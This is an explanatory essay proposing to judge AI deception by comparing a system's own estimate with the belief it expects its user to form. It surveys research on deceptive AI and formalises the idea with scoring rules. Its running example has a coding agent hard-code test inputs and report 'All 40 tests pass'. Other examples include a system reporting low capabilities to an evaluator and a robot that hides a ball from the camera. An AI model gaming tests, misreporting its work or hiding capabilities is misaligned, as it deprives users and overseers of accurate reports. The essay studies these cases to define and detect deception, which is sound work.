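# Judging AI deception by the system's own model of its user

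## What does it mean to judge deception by what the system expects its user to believe?

Researchers now study deception by artificial intelligence (AI) as a subject in its own right, chiefly because of large language models. These neural networks learn from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them further to answer questions, hold conversations and do work such as programming. People often believe what such a system tells them without checking it, including what it says about its own work. Developers test a system before they release it, but they learn little from the tests if the system can mislead them about its abilities or aims.

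Calling a system deceptive means making a claim about what somebody came to believe, but nobody has a trusted way to measure what a user believes after reading a message. One proposal instead uses a prediction that the system may already make about what the user will believe. Under this proposal, a system deceives when it picks a message because it expects the user to end up believing something the system takes to be false, whether or not the user actually does.

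### Why deception depends on belief

Checking only whether a system's statements are false would miss some deception and flag some statements that mislead nobody. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Mahon 2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects many philosophers' examples of both. In one, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before, so she has tried to deceive John without lying. In another, a servant says something false without misleading anybody, telling an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" and expecting him to understand that it is not a good moment to call.

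In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, fascist guards interrogate a prisoner about where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner believes the man is with his cousins but tells the guards that the man is in the cemetery, and he turns out to be there. The prisoner's statement is true and the guards end up with a correct belief, but on the traditional definition he lied, because he believed the statement was false and meant the guards to believe it.

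A deceiver therefore needs some idea of what the other person thinks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) credits this point to the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, who observed in 1983 that a deceiver has to conceive of the other person's wrong belief as a sub-goal in a plan. AI companies have also adopted the broad notion. For example, Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" and similar means.

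### A running example

In this invented example, a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a bug in a project with 40 automated tests. The agent does not find the fault. Instead, it writes code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers, so every test passes but the program still fails on other inputs. The proposition at stake is "the bug is fixed".

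The *system's estimate*, q, is the probability the system itself gives to the proposition, here q = 0.05. The *predicted belief*, b, is the probability the system expects the user to give to the proposition after a particular message. The *actual belief*, u, is the probability the user gives to it after that message. The *user model* is whatever inside the system carries its information about the user, including what the user knows and believes. The predicted belief comes from the user model.

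| What the agent tells the user | Predicted belief (b) that the bug is fixed |
|---|---|
| "All 40 tests pass" | 0.90 |
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| A full account of what it did | 0.06 |

Like Mary's answer, "All 40 tests pass" is true. But the agent predicts that the sentence will leave the user 90% confident of something the agent considers only 5% likely. If the agent chose the sentence because it would have that effect, it deceived the user.

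### Three places to get the belief from

Anyone who defines deception by its effect on belief has to choose which belief to use: the user's actual belief, the belief predicted by an *outside model of the user* (a model of human belief built separately from the system being judged), or the belief the system itself predicts the user will have.

The best-known definition of AI deception depends on what people actually come to believe. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, defined deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They chose a behavioural definition because it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires. Their definition covers bluffs by the poker program Pluribus, chatbots that agree with whomever they are talking to, and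 models that repeat common misconceptions. It is a sensible choice for cataloguing risks, since a false belief can do the same damage whether a plan or a habit produced it.

The drawback is that "deception" then covers very different things. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a system that was trained on human feedback to pick up a ball but learned instead to block the camera's view of the ball with its hand, which gave the people watching a false impression of success. The system need not have represented a viewer at all. A catalogue of AI risks, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), goes further and counts honest errors as a kind of deception when outputs mislead because the system's own picture of the world is wrong.

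Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the point with a thought experiment. One coin decides whether a system will trade on inside information, and a second decides whether it will admit to the trade. In a quarter of runs the system trades and does not admit it, and a judge who looks only at the outcome will call those runs deceitful. But the mechanism did not select the denial for its effect on anyone's beliefs. Park and colleagues could reply that random denials are not systematic. Shkolnikov answers by biasing the coins, which makes the pattern regular without making it any more intentional. The biased coins meet the requirement that the pattern be systematic, though perhaps not Park and colleagues' further requirement that the false beliefs serve some outcome. Shkolnikov concludes that their definition is useful for classifying risks but too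 coarse for explaining why a system behaved as it did.

In practice, developers also cannot survey every user after every message, and asking a user "how sure are you that the bug is fixed?" may well prompt them to check.

A separate model can estimate what the user believes, which removes the need to ask. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models hold conversations such as a house sale, in which the seller knows the house's true features and the buyer does not. A separate language model estimated the buyer's beliefs throughout the dialogue. The researchers scored the seller by "belief misalignment", the distance between those beliefs and the facts, and found that this score matched human judgments of deception more closely than the other measures they tried. The approach therefore works,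 at least when the experimenters write the facts themselves. *OpenDeception* has a similar component, a network that estimates how susceptible a user is, and another that infers deceptive intent from an agent's reasoning.

However, the verdict can be no better than the outside model. The formal listener that Abdulhai and colleagues describe is deliberately naive. It takes whatever the speaker states about a feature to be true with high probability, while many house buyers are more skeptical. Their score also measures beliefs against the truth, which the seller knows in the house sale. Outside the laboratory, the speaker may not know the truth, and often nobody yet knows whether the bug is fixed.

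Suppose the user in the running example has seen this trick before. She reads "all 40 tests pass", opens the code, and ends up with a belief of u = 0.10. An outside model of the typical programmer might have predicted 0.70, and the agent predicted 0.90. If we judged the agent by her actual belief, we would find almost no deception, but if we judged it by its own prediction, we would find that it tried to deceive her and failed.

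### What attracts people to the system's own prediction

Many safety researchers want that last verdict. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as *attempting* to systematically cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. It presents the word "attempting" as a deliberate departure from the definition by Park and colleagues, which measures success. A developer would rather learn of an attempt when a sceptical engineer catches it than wait for one to succeed. Counting failed attempts does stretch ordinary English, in which deceiving people means actually fooling them.

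This standard also excludes honest mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes to be true, and notes that even an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) uses the same distinction to test language models. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with the model's own belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. If the coding agent had put q at 0.95 and been wrong, its cheerful message would have been a mistake about the software rather than deception.

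The main attraction is that both numbers come from the system, so nobody has to find out whether the bug is really fixed or ask the user what they believe. *Position* (2026), a paper on what values AI should follow, describes honesty defined by a system's own probabilities as "auditable against an internal referent". That remark concerns only the system's own estimate, whereas the proposal here also takes the user's predicted belief from inside the system. A system that has worked with one person for months could well predict that person's beliefs better than any model an outsider would build, though this is only a hope about capable systems.

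The obvious difficulty is extracting the numbers from the system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty is left "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Judging deception by the system's own prediction requires insight into both what the system takes to be true and what it expects the user to think.

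### An idea in pieces

No single paper seems to have founded the proposal, and parts of it are old. Lee and Wilks (1997) used nested beliefs to handle deception in a model of dialogue, in *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*. Suppose a computer believes that Mark is present and that David believes so too. If David then says that Mark isn't here, the computer concludes that David wants it to believe something he does not believe himself, rather than that he has changed his mind. *Truthful AI* (2021) later made the general point that an account of AI honesty first needs an account of AI beliefs.

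More recent definitions each include part of this standard. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) requires the receiver's belief to be out of line with the *signaler's* belief, but not necessarily false. This takes account of what the system believes, but it still relies on what the receiver actually believes, and the paper avoids attributing intention to the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows from research on animals and reserves "complex" deception for an action that an agent takes because of its effect on another's mental state. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have just learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs has a belief about how the opponent will react, and would act differently if that belief were different.

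*Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) gives the closest explicit statement of this proposal. Berger defines a strategic deceiver as one that believes p is false, wants its target to believe p, believes its behaviour will make the target believe p, and behaves as it does because of those attitudes. This covers nearly all of the proposal, but Berger also requires that p actually be false and that the behaviour actually mislead the target or keep the target from the truth, so the engineer who saw through the test report would not count as a victim. He also treats belief as all-or-nothing, while the running example uses degrees of belief. A precise version with probabilities must also specify how large a difference matters and how to establish that the attitudes caused the behaviour.

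### What "belief" means when said of a language model

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, at each layer before it produces each word. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a statement in the input is true. A probe is one kind of *readout*, which is any procedure that turns a system's internal state into a statement of what the system represents. Researchers need to be careful about whose belief a readout reports. In research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to extract the information a network holds, the standard worry is a "human simulator" that gives the answer a person would reach.

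None of this requires a model to have beliefs as people have them. Berger counts as a belief any state that plays the right part in guiding behaviour, and would credit a thermostat with a very limited one. Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean a consistent internalisation of facts that guides a model's answers. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. On that view, the belief need not be a separate component of the network. For example, a chess program may favour a certain kind of attack regularly enough for an opponent to exploit, even though each instance results from a general search and no part of the program represents the attack. Such a regularity is a *tacit representation*, and a probe might not detect it.

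Beliefs in this sense can also be unstable. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was a different model, Qwen. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim and concluded that the instructions had probably changed what it believed about itself. A figure such as q = 0.05 is therefore an idealisation. It applies to a system in a particular context and is not simply the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as the next word.

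Attribution is somewhat easier with coding agents, because they act as well as talk. Smith and colleagues point out that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent asserts. The code that recognises 40 test inputs is evidence, independent of any probe, that the agent did not believe the bug was fixed. It is much weaker evidence of what the agent expected the user to think. To test that, an investigator has to change what the user knows and see whether the agent's choice of message changes. Shkolnikov ran controlled experiments of this general kind on two families of openly available models, and reports direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a false report.

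## How can the idea be turned into a precise definition?

The coding agent from the running example is choosing what to tell the user. It predicts that after reading message m, she will assign probability b(m) to the bug being fixed. The agent's own probability is q = 0.05, whatever message it sends. A definition of deception has to cover how b(m) differs from q, how much of that difference comes from the message, and why the agent chose that message.

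### Three conditions

The *belief gap* is b(m) − q. It is 0.85 for "All 40 tests pass", 0.35 for silence and 0.01 for the full account. The gap can also be negative. If the agent had fixed the bug, put q at 0.95 and expected a pessimistic report to leave the user at 0.10, the gap would be −0.85, and the agent would be hiding an ability rather than claiming one it lacks. No natural threshold separates a harmless gap from a serious one, but the user's decision often provides a threshold. If she accepts code once she is 80% confident in it, the test report raises her confidence enough for her to accept it, while silence does not.

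A second condition is *contribution*. The message must leave the user further from q than she would be under some baseline, such as hearing nothing. A large gap alone does not establish this. Suppose a user is 95% sure that the bug is fixed, and the agent tells her that some results look odd, expecting this to bring her down to 60%. The gap is still 0.55, although the message moved her towards the agent's own view.

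The third condition is *intention*. In its simplest form, the agent would have chosen differently had it expected the message not to mislead. This works when the agent has another promising message, but it can fail when no other message would have achieved its goal. Suppose the agent gains 1 point if the user accepts its code and 0.1 for saving her time, and it is choosing between the test report and the full account. It expects 1.1 points from the test report and none from the full account. Had it expected her to see through the test report, it would still have expected 0.1 points from it, so it would have sent it anyway. Under this simple condition, the agent did not intend to mislead her, even though the false belief was its main reason for sending the message.

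*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from foreseen side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it. When an agent has several reasons, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good.

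In the coding agent's case, if the full account left the user just as convinced and took her no longer to read, it would also be worth 1.1 points. Neither change would be enough alone (the first gives 1.0 and the second 0.1), so the agent intended both outcomes, including the false belief. If the agent had cared only about saving time, the false belief would have been a side effect, like Alice's car. The definition also covers means to an end, which matters because few systems would want a false belief for its own sake. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, and an agent that wants its code accepted can intend the belief that gets it accepted.

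Put together, a system deceives a user about a proposition by sending message m when:

1. the predicted belief b(m) lies far from the system's own estimate q;
2. b(m) lies further from q than the predicted belief under the baseline;
3. the system chose m at least partly to produce that belief, in the sense just described.

None of the conditions includes the user's actual belief, u. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) similarly defines deception as a language model's deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. It adapts this definition from one in psychology that covers attempts "whether successful or not".

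### Scoring the gap

The three conditions give a yes-or-no answer. To score how misleading a message is, we can calculate how wrong the system should expect the user to be.

Let X be 1 if the bug is fixed and 0 if it is not. A user who gives the proposition probability b has a squared error of (b − X)². The agent thinks X = 1 has probability q, so it expects her error to be

q(1 − b)² + (1 − q)b² = b² − 2qb + q = (b − q)² + q(1 − q).

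The last term comes from the agent's own uncertainty and would remain even if the user shared the agent's estimate. In the example it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The rest, (b − q)², is the error the agent could have avoided by bringing the user to its own estimate. This is 0.7225 for "All 40 tests pass", 0.1225 for silence and 0.0001 for the full account.

The score squares the error because expected squared error is lowest exactly when the user's belief b equals the agent's estimate q. The closest published measure, the "belief misalignment" of Abdulhai and colleagues, uses the absolute distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts. That is harmless in their dialogues, where the experimenters know whether each fact is true, but not when the speaker is unsure. Suppose the agent puts the probability that the bug is fixed at 0.30. A user who shares that estimate has an expected absolute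 error of 0.42, while a user who is certain that the bug is not fixed has an expected absolute error of only 0.30. A system trained to minimise expected absolute error would therefore learn to push users into certainty it did not share.

The derivation assumes the agent predicts one definite belief, but a real system would be unsure what a user will believe after reading a message. Suppose q is 0.5, and the agent expects an ambiguous message to completely convince half its readers that the bug is fixed and the other half that it is not. The average predicted belief is 0.5, so the gap is zero, yet every reader ends up 0.5 away from the agent's estimate. A score that uses only the average would miss messages that divide an audience in this way. If b is the average predicted belief, the expected avoidable error is (b − q)² plus the variance of the predicted beliefs, which is 0.25 here. This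 assumes that the user's belief does not depend on whether the bug is fixed, as it would if she checked.

### What to compare the message with

Contribution is the avoidable error after the message minus the avoidable error under a baseline. Natural choices of baseline are silence, the belief the user held before the message, and the most informative message available. Silence and prior belief can differ because people read meaning into silence. Suppose the user was 60% confident before the agent replied that it had fixed what she asked it to, since it usually does, and that hearing nothing would lower her confidence to 40%. Suppose also that the agent could send a half-admission that "a few tests needed special handling", which it expects would leave her 30% confident.

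| Message | Avoidable error | Change from silence | Change from prior belief | Change from full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All 40 tests pass" | 0.7225 | +0.6000 | +0.4200 | +0.7224 |
| Nothing | 0.1225 | 0 | −0.1800 | +0.1224 |
| "A few tests needed special handling" | 0.0625 | −0.0600 | −0.2400 | +0.0624 |
| Full account | 0.0001 | −0.1224 | −0.3024 | 0 |

The test report misleads whichever baseline is used, but the verdict on silence depends on the baseline. Compared with her prior belief, silence even counts as an improvement, because she takes it as a bad sign. Only a comparison with the full account shows that the agent is withholding something when it stays silent or makes the half-admission.

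Abdulhai and colleagues use the listener's prior belief as the baseline. They take the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth at the end of the dialogue, subtract the distance before the speaker's first utterance, and divide by the number of the speaker's utterances. Across 60 dialogues that people rated for deceptiveness, this score had a correlation of 0.788 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.738 for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, and 0.609 for a count of false statements. The difference between the first two correlations is small for a sample of 60 dialogues, but the results suggest that people judge deception more by how the listener's beliefs change than by how many statements are false.

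Using the user's prior belief as the baseline can miss deception that is repeated over time. If an agent misleads a user on Monday and repeats the claim on Tuesday, the second message doesn't register as deceptive because her belief was already wrong. Using her belief at the start of the dialogue as the baseline solves this within one dialogue but not across several. The definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* includes *maintaining* a belief that the speaker considers false, which a message can do without moving the user's belief further from what the speaker considers true. Detecting this requires comparing the message with something the speaker could have said to correct the belief.

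That favours the most informative message, but this baseline needs limits. Almost any short answer is less informative than the fullest possible one, so the baseline makes nearly every summary look slightly misleading, and only the intention condition separates concealment from brevity. The candidates should also be limited to messages the system believes, because the most informative message might otherwise be a lie. For example, if a user always discounts the agent's claims, the false statement that no tests pass could bring her closest to the agent's real estimate. A workable baseline is therefore the message with the smallest predicted avoidable error among those the system believes and could reasonably have sent.

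### Deception in structural causal games

Francis Rhys Ward and his co-workers developed the best-known formal definition of AI deception using *structural causal games*, which apply diagrams of cause and effect to game theory. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A structural causal game is a graph with three kinds of variable: chance events, the agents' decisions, and the utilities the agents try to maximise. Arrows show which variables influence others and what each agent can observe when it decides. The chance events and the agents' policies determine everything else, so one can change a single element and recalculate the outcome.

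In this framework, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition when S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate it with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak S that retreats honestly gets attacked and scores 1. If it defends instead, T believes it is strong and doesn't attack, and S scores 2, so S defends whether it is strong or weak.

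When S is weak, all three parts of the definition hold. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and collect 3 points, so it defends to prevent the attack. T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong. S is not strong and does not believe that it is.

The belief gap here is large. S knows that it is weak, so q = 0 for "S is strong", while T gives it 0.9, and the avoidable error is 0.81. But T already believed this before S acted, and because both types defend, T learns nothing from seeing S defend. Measured against T's prior belief, the signal contributes zero. The deception appears only in comparison with an honest policy, under which T would have seen a weak S retreat. Sahbane and colleagues use an algorithm that makes this comparison. It checks a policy for deception relative to a reference policy by going through every possible setting of the game. They used it during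 training to block deceptive policies, and in two small games the agent learned the best honest policy. They describe the games as simplistic, and checking every setting would soon become impossible in a realistic one.

### Moving the user's belief inside the system's model

Ward and colleagues' definition requires T to hold a false belief. T's real policy determines what T believes, and the real state of the world determines whether that belief is false. S's opinion of T doesn't affect this condition. The sceptical engineer who saw through the test report holds no false belief, so under this definition the agent did not deceive her.

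Intention, by contrast, depends on how the agent sees the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with the story of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts a definition of intent to structural causal games, notes that it arguably makes sense to judge an agent's intent only relative to that agent's own beliefs. But it assumes that all the agents have a common prior and know the structure of the game. Under that assumption, it hardly matters whether intent is judged by S's beliefs or by the facts, because S's beliefs about T are correct.

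*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) provides the mathematics for dropping that assumption. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a closely related kind of graph. In the paper's version, each agent has its own subjective game, which includes its beliefs about the other agents' beliefs, and any of these beliefs can be wrong.

In their example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The human can already see which, and wants to know whether the system will report it truthfully. The system wrongly thinks that the human sees only its report and will deploy it only if it seems weak, so it thinks its best plan is always to report low capabilities. When its capabilities are high, the human sees the lie and refuses to deploy it.

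The human never holds a false belief about the system's capabilities, so there is no deception under Ward and colleagues' definition. In the system's subjective game, however, all three conditions for deception hold when the report is compared with an honest one. The system knows that "my capabilities are low" is false, so q = 0. It would send the same report in either case, so it expects the human to learn nothing from it and stay at the prior, b = 0.9. It chose the report to keep the human from discovering the truth.

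The definition uses b in place of T's real belief and q in place of the real state of the world, so it depends only on the system's own model. The drawback is that if the system misjudges what the user knows and misleads her by accident, b stays close to q and the result counts as miscommunication, however much harm it does.

The system also needs a model of the user that includes her beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues define models of limited depth. In the shallowest, the agent treats everyone else as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour and no beliefs. A coding agent with such a model could predict that the user will accept its code after reading "All 40 tests pass" without predicting what she believes, so it would have no b to compare with q.

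### Beliefs defined by behaviour

Ward's framework defines belief through action, which avoids the question of what goes on inside an agent. As Sahbane and colleagues put it, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. The definition applies equally to people, reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour, and prove that this definition matches the subjective one if the agent reliably does what is best for it when circumstances change.

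The behavioural definition of belief is too coarse for this purpose. It is all-or-nothing, so a user who accepts the code at 81% confidence and one who accepts it at 99% count as believing the same thing. It also depends on the decision at hand. A user who always runs her own tests before accepting anything would act the same way whether or not the bug was fixed, so by this definition she has no belief about it.

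An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), shows the problems that can arise when a definition leaves out explicit beliefs. It defines an incentive to deceive using only how agents influence one another. S has an incentive to deceive T about some fact if S has an incentive to influence T that would disappear if T could observe the fact, and if T acts differently from how it would act on observing it. Because the baseline is T's behaviour on seeing the truth, the definition is very broad, and can even cover an AI system that blocks an intelligence report it has not read. The researchers acknowledge that S's action may influence T both by conveying information and in some other way, and that their definition cannot separate the two without modelling beliefs explicitly. A coding agent's message might well do both, for instance by reassuring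 the user about the bug while flattering her into accepting the code.

One could apply the behavioural test to the agent's predictions about the user's beliefs. The agent counts as predicting that the user will believe the bug is fixed when it acts as it would if it saw that she believed this, and would act differently if it saw that she did not. Experiments can test for this by changing what the user knows, but Smith and colleagues point out that with language models these changes may have unintended effects. A model may take a description of a new situation as an instruction to play a role, and from outside it is hard to tell whether the experimenter has changed its beliefs, started a role-play or given it a reason to mislead.

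Experiments with altered scenarios show what a system would do across many cases, but the definition concerns the values of q and b when the system chose a particular message. What a deceptive system says is also poor evidence of its own estimate, because a good liar talks as though the claim were true. The proposal therefore needs a readout of the system's internal state, and researchers can use behavioural experiments to test whether that readout is reliable.

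### Planners that lie with an explicit model of the listener

Researchers can already inspect all of these quantities in one branch of AI, automated planning. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using an explicit model of the starting situation and of what each action requires and does. It can hold a second model of what a human observer thinks the situation is.

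*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) used this pair of models to generate explanations. Suppose a robot takes a detour because a corridor is blocked. The plan is the best one in the robot's model, but it looks foolish to an observer who thinks the corridor is clear. The explanation is whatever change to the observer's model makes the robot's plan the best one there too, in this case "the corridor is blocked". *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the 2017 method assumes the user's model is known. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that the method treats the human as a perfectly rational decision-maker, though studies have found the explanations useful.

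The 2017 method required every explanation to fit the planner's own model. The paper also pointed out that without this requirement, the planner can offer explanations that are false according to that model. The planner can find such lies with the same search it uses for honest explanations, with only the constraint removed.

*Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026) develops this into a framework for simulating lying agents, so that organisations can prepare for them. The speaker has its own model, a model of the listener, and a search procedure that looks for the smallest set of false statements that would make the speaker's conduct look sensible to the listener. A researcher can find everything the definition needs in the program. The value of q is 1 if a statement holds in the speaker's own model and 0 if it doesn't, and b is given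 by whether the statement holds in the updated listener model. The intention can be read from the search objective, because the program selects a statement for its effect on the listener's model.

The framework also distinguishes predicted belief from actual belief. The program assumes that the listener believes whatever it is told. In a preliminary study, 42 people watched a simulated robot and had to stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. When the robot gave no explanation for its detour, 16 of 21 people stopped it, compared with 1 of 21 when it gave a false explanation. The program's assumption was largely accurate for this simple task and trusting audience, but the robot would be classified the same way under the definition even if nobody had believed it.

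Language models have no comparable explicit model of what the listener thinks. Cates and Sreedharan consider it a stretch to call chatbots liars. In their view, a chatbot deceives intentionally only if it has both a model of reality that conflicts with what it says and an objective that the false belief would serve. Planners don't always need an explicit model of the user either. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes "model-free" methods that work without one, and warns that their explanations may be whatever users find satisfying rather than what is true. A language model that learned from users' approval could similarly give misleading answers without predicting what users will believe.

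### Which propositions count

The score so far covers one proposition, but a message affects many beliefs. The obvious extension is a weighted sum of (b − q)² over a list of propositions, but the verdict can then depend on which propositions are listed.

The list has to include what the user will infer as well as what the agent literally says. Otherwise, every misleading truth would score zero. "All 40 tests pass" would, for example, because the agent and the user would both be sure that the tests pass.

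The list of propositions also cannot contain only the conclusion that matters to the user. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a white lie in which teammates justify their plan by falsely saying that a door is blocked, because this is quicker than the real explanation and satisfies the listener. If the list contains only "this plan is the right one", which the speakers believe, the lie closes a gap between their beliefs and the listener's. The lie counts as opening a gap only if the list also includes "the door is blocked", which the speakers don't believe.

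Cates and Sreedharan's framework shows how much a measure can miss when a belief is left off the list. Their program minimises the number of false statements, which equals a sum of squared gaps with equal weights because every belief in it is 0 or 1. But the listener is also wrong about the speaker's real goal throughout, and the program doesn't count that error. An agent could score well on such a measure by telling one small lie that protects a much larger false belief.

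Equal weights also cause problems. Abdulhai and colleagues weight every feature of a house equally, which suits a short list that the experimenters wrote. On a longer list, an agent could offset one serious deception with accurate remarks about trivia. A gap of 0.85 on one proposition and none on nine others gives an average score of about 0.07. Near-duplicates inflate the sum, since including both "the bug is fixed" and "the program now works" would count the same deception twice.

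Weighting by the user's decision deals with most of this. Ward's behavioural definition already links belief to decisions, because T has a belief about a proposition only if observing the truth could change what T does. One can keep that link but replace all-or-nothing belief with a weight on each proposition for how much the user stands to lose by being wrong about it. The stakes matter most for small probabilities, where squared error is nearly flat. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its change will erase the user's files and leads her to think the chance is 0.1%, the avoidable error is only 0.0024, about a three-hundredth of the figure for the test report. A heavy enough weight on losing the files would make this small error count heavily against the agent.

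The system being judged should not choose the list or the weights, since it could pick ones that make it look honest. Someone else has to decide what the user needed to know, ideally before seeing the message, and will have to guess which false beliefs might be useful to a capable system.

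## Which cases does this definition catch, and which does it miss?

The table below compares the belief the agent predicts with the belief the user forms about a single proposition, "the bug is fixed". The agent's own estimate is q = 0.05 in every case, and a "false belief" is one far above that estimate. In the top row, the agent chose its message to produce the belief it predicted.

| | The user forms a false belief | The user does not |
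|---|---|---|
| The agent expects a false belief | Successful deception: the agent reports "All 40 tests pass" and predicts b = 0.90, and the user ends up at u = 0.90 | Attempted deception: the agent sends the same report and predicts b = 0.90, but a wary user stays at u = 0.30 |
| The agent does not expect one | Harm without deception: the agent says it "hard-coded the expected outputs" and predicts b = 0.06, but the user misunderstands and ends up at u = 0.85 | Honest communication: the agent gives the full account and predicts b = 0.06, and the user ends up at u = 0.06 |

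The wary user, like the sceptical engineer, is not taken in. She was 30% confident before she read the report and 30% confident afterwards.

In the bottom-left cell, the agent believes the user is a programmer who would know that hard-coded outputs leave the bug in place. She is actually a manager who doesn't know the term "hard-coded" and reads it as good news. She releases the code and loses as much as a deceived user would, but under the definition the agent only miscommunicated.

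In these two cells, measuring users' actual beliefs leads to a different verdict. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their belief misalignment score can understate deception when the listener is sceptical and overstate it when the listener misreads the speaker. The better standard depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to warn users needs to know what those users believe, while someone deciding whether to trust the agent with another task needs to know what it was trying to do.

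### Truths, silences and fictions

The definition covers misleading truths such as "All 40 tests pass", but some are harder to measure. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer needs many bedrooms, assumes that the two go together, and visits a house that does not suit her. If the seller mentioned the bathrooms because it expected her to assume this, it deceived her. Otherwise the case belongs in the bottom-left cell. The researchers left linked features like these out of their experiments because human annotators would have struggled to judge them, so we can learn little about this kind of deception from the score's agreement with human ratings.

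Omission is harder to classify. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads someone into a false conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone from acquiring a true belief is enough for deception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that while working on the bug, the agent discovers that the program leaks passwords (q = 0.95) and says nothing. The user has never considered this and would give it a probability of 0.02. The gap is −0.93, and with the most informative message as the baseline, the verdict depends on intention. The agent deceived her if it kept quiet so that she would accept the code, but not if it left the leak out because she had asked only about the bug, though she would still have good reason to complain.

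An AI can withhold information and still leave people with reasonable beliefs. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistants that share a human's goals but may observe different things. They prove that even an ideal assistant must sometimes obstruct the human's view, for instance to signal something more important. An assistant may also obstruct the view because a person makes more mistakes when shown everything. A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The researchers therefore call this "interference" rather than deception.

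The belief gap can be large on any single occasion. If the assistant knows that a statement is false and hides the evidence, a human who would otherwise have learned the truth may still give it a probability of 0.5. Over many such occasions, a calibrated person's positive and negative gaps cancel out on average, unless an agent pushes her belief in one direction. A reviewer who looked only at single messages could therefore mistake a helpful assistant for a deceptive one.

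Flattery is deceptive under the definition only when the agent expects it to change a belief. If the agent considers the user's design poor and praises it so that she will think it is good, the praise is ordinary deception. If the agent expects her to take the praise as politeness, it is not deceptive, because the agent predicts no change in her belief. The definition misses flattery that influences her through her mood, such as a compliment that makes her accept the code without thinking about whether the bug is fixed. This may be manipulation, but it doesn't rely on a false belief about the code.

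In role-play, a system can say many false things without deceiving anybody. A user who asks a chatbot to play a ship's computer will not come to believe that she is near a failing reactor, and if the chatbot predicts this, the definition does not count its false statements as deception. But if a character claims to be a doctor and recommends a dose, and the system expects the user to take the advice seriously, the definition applies as it would outside the role-play.

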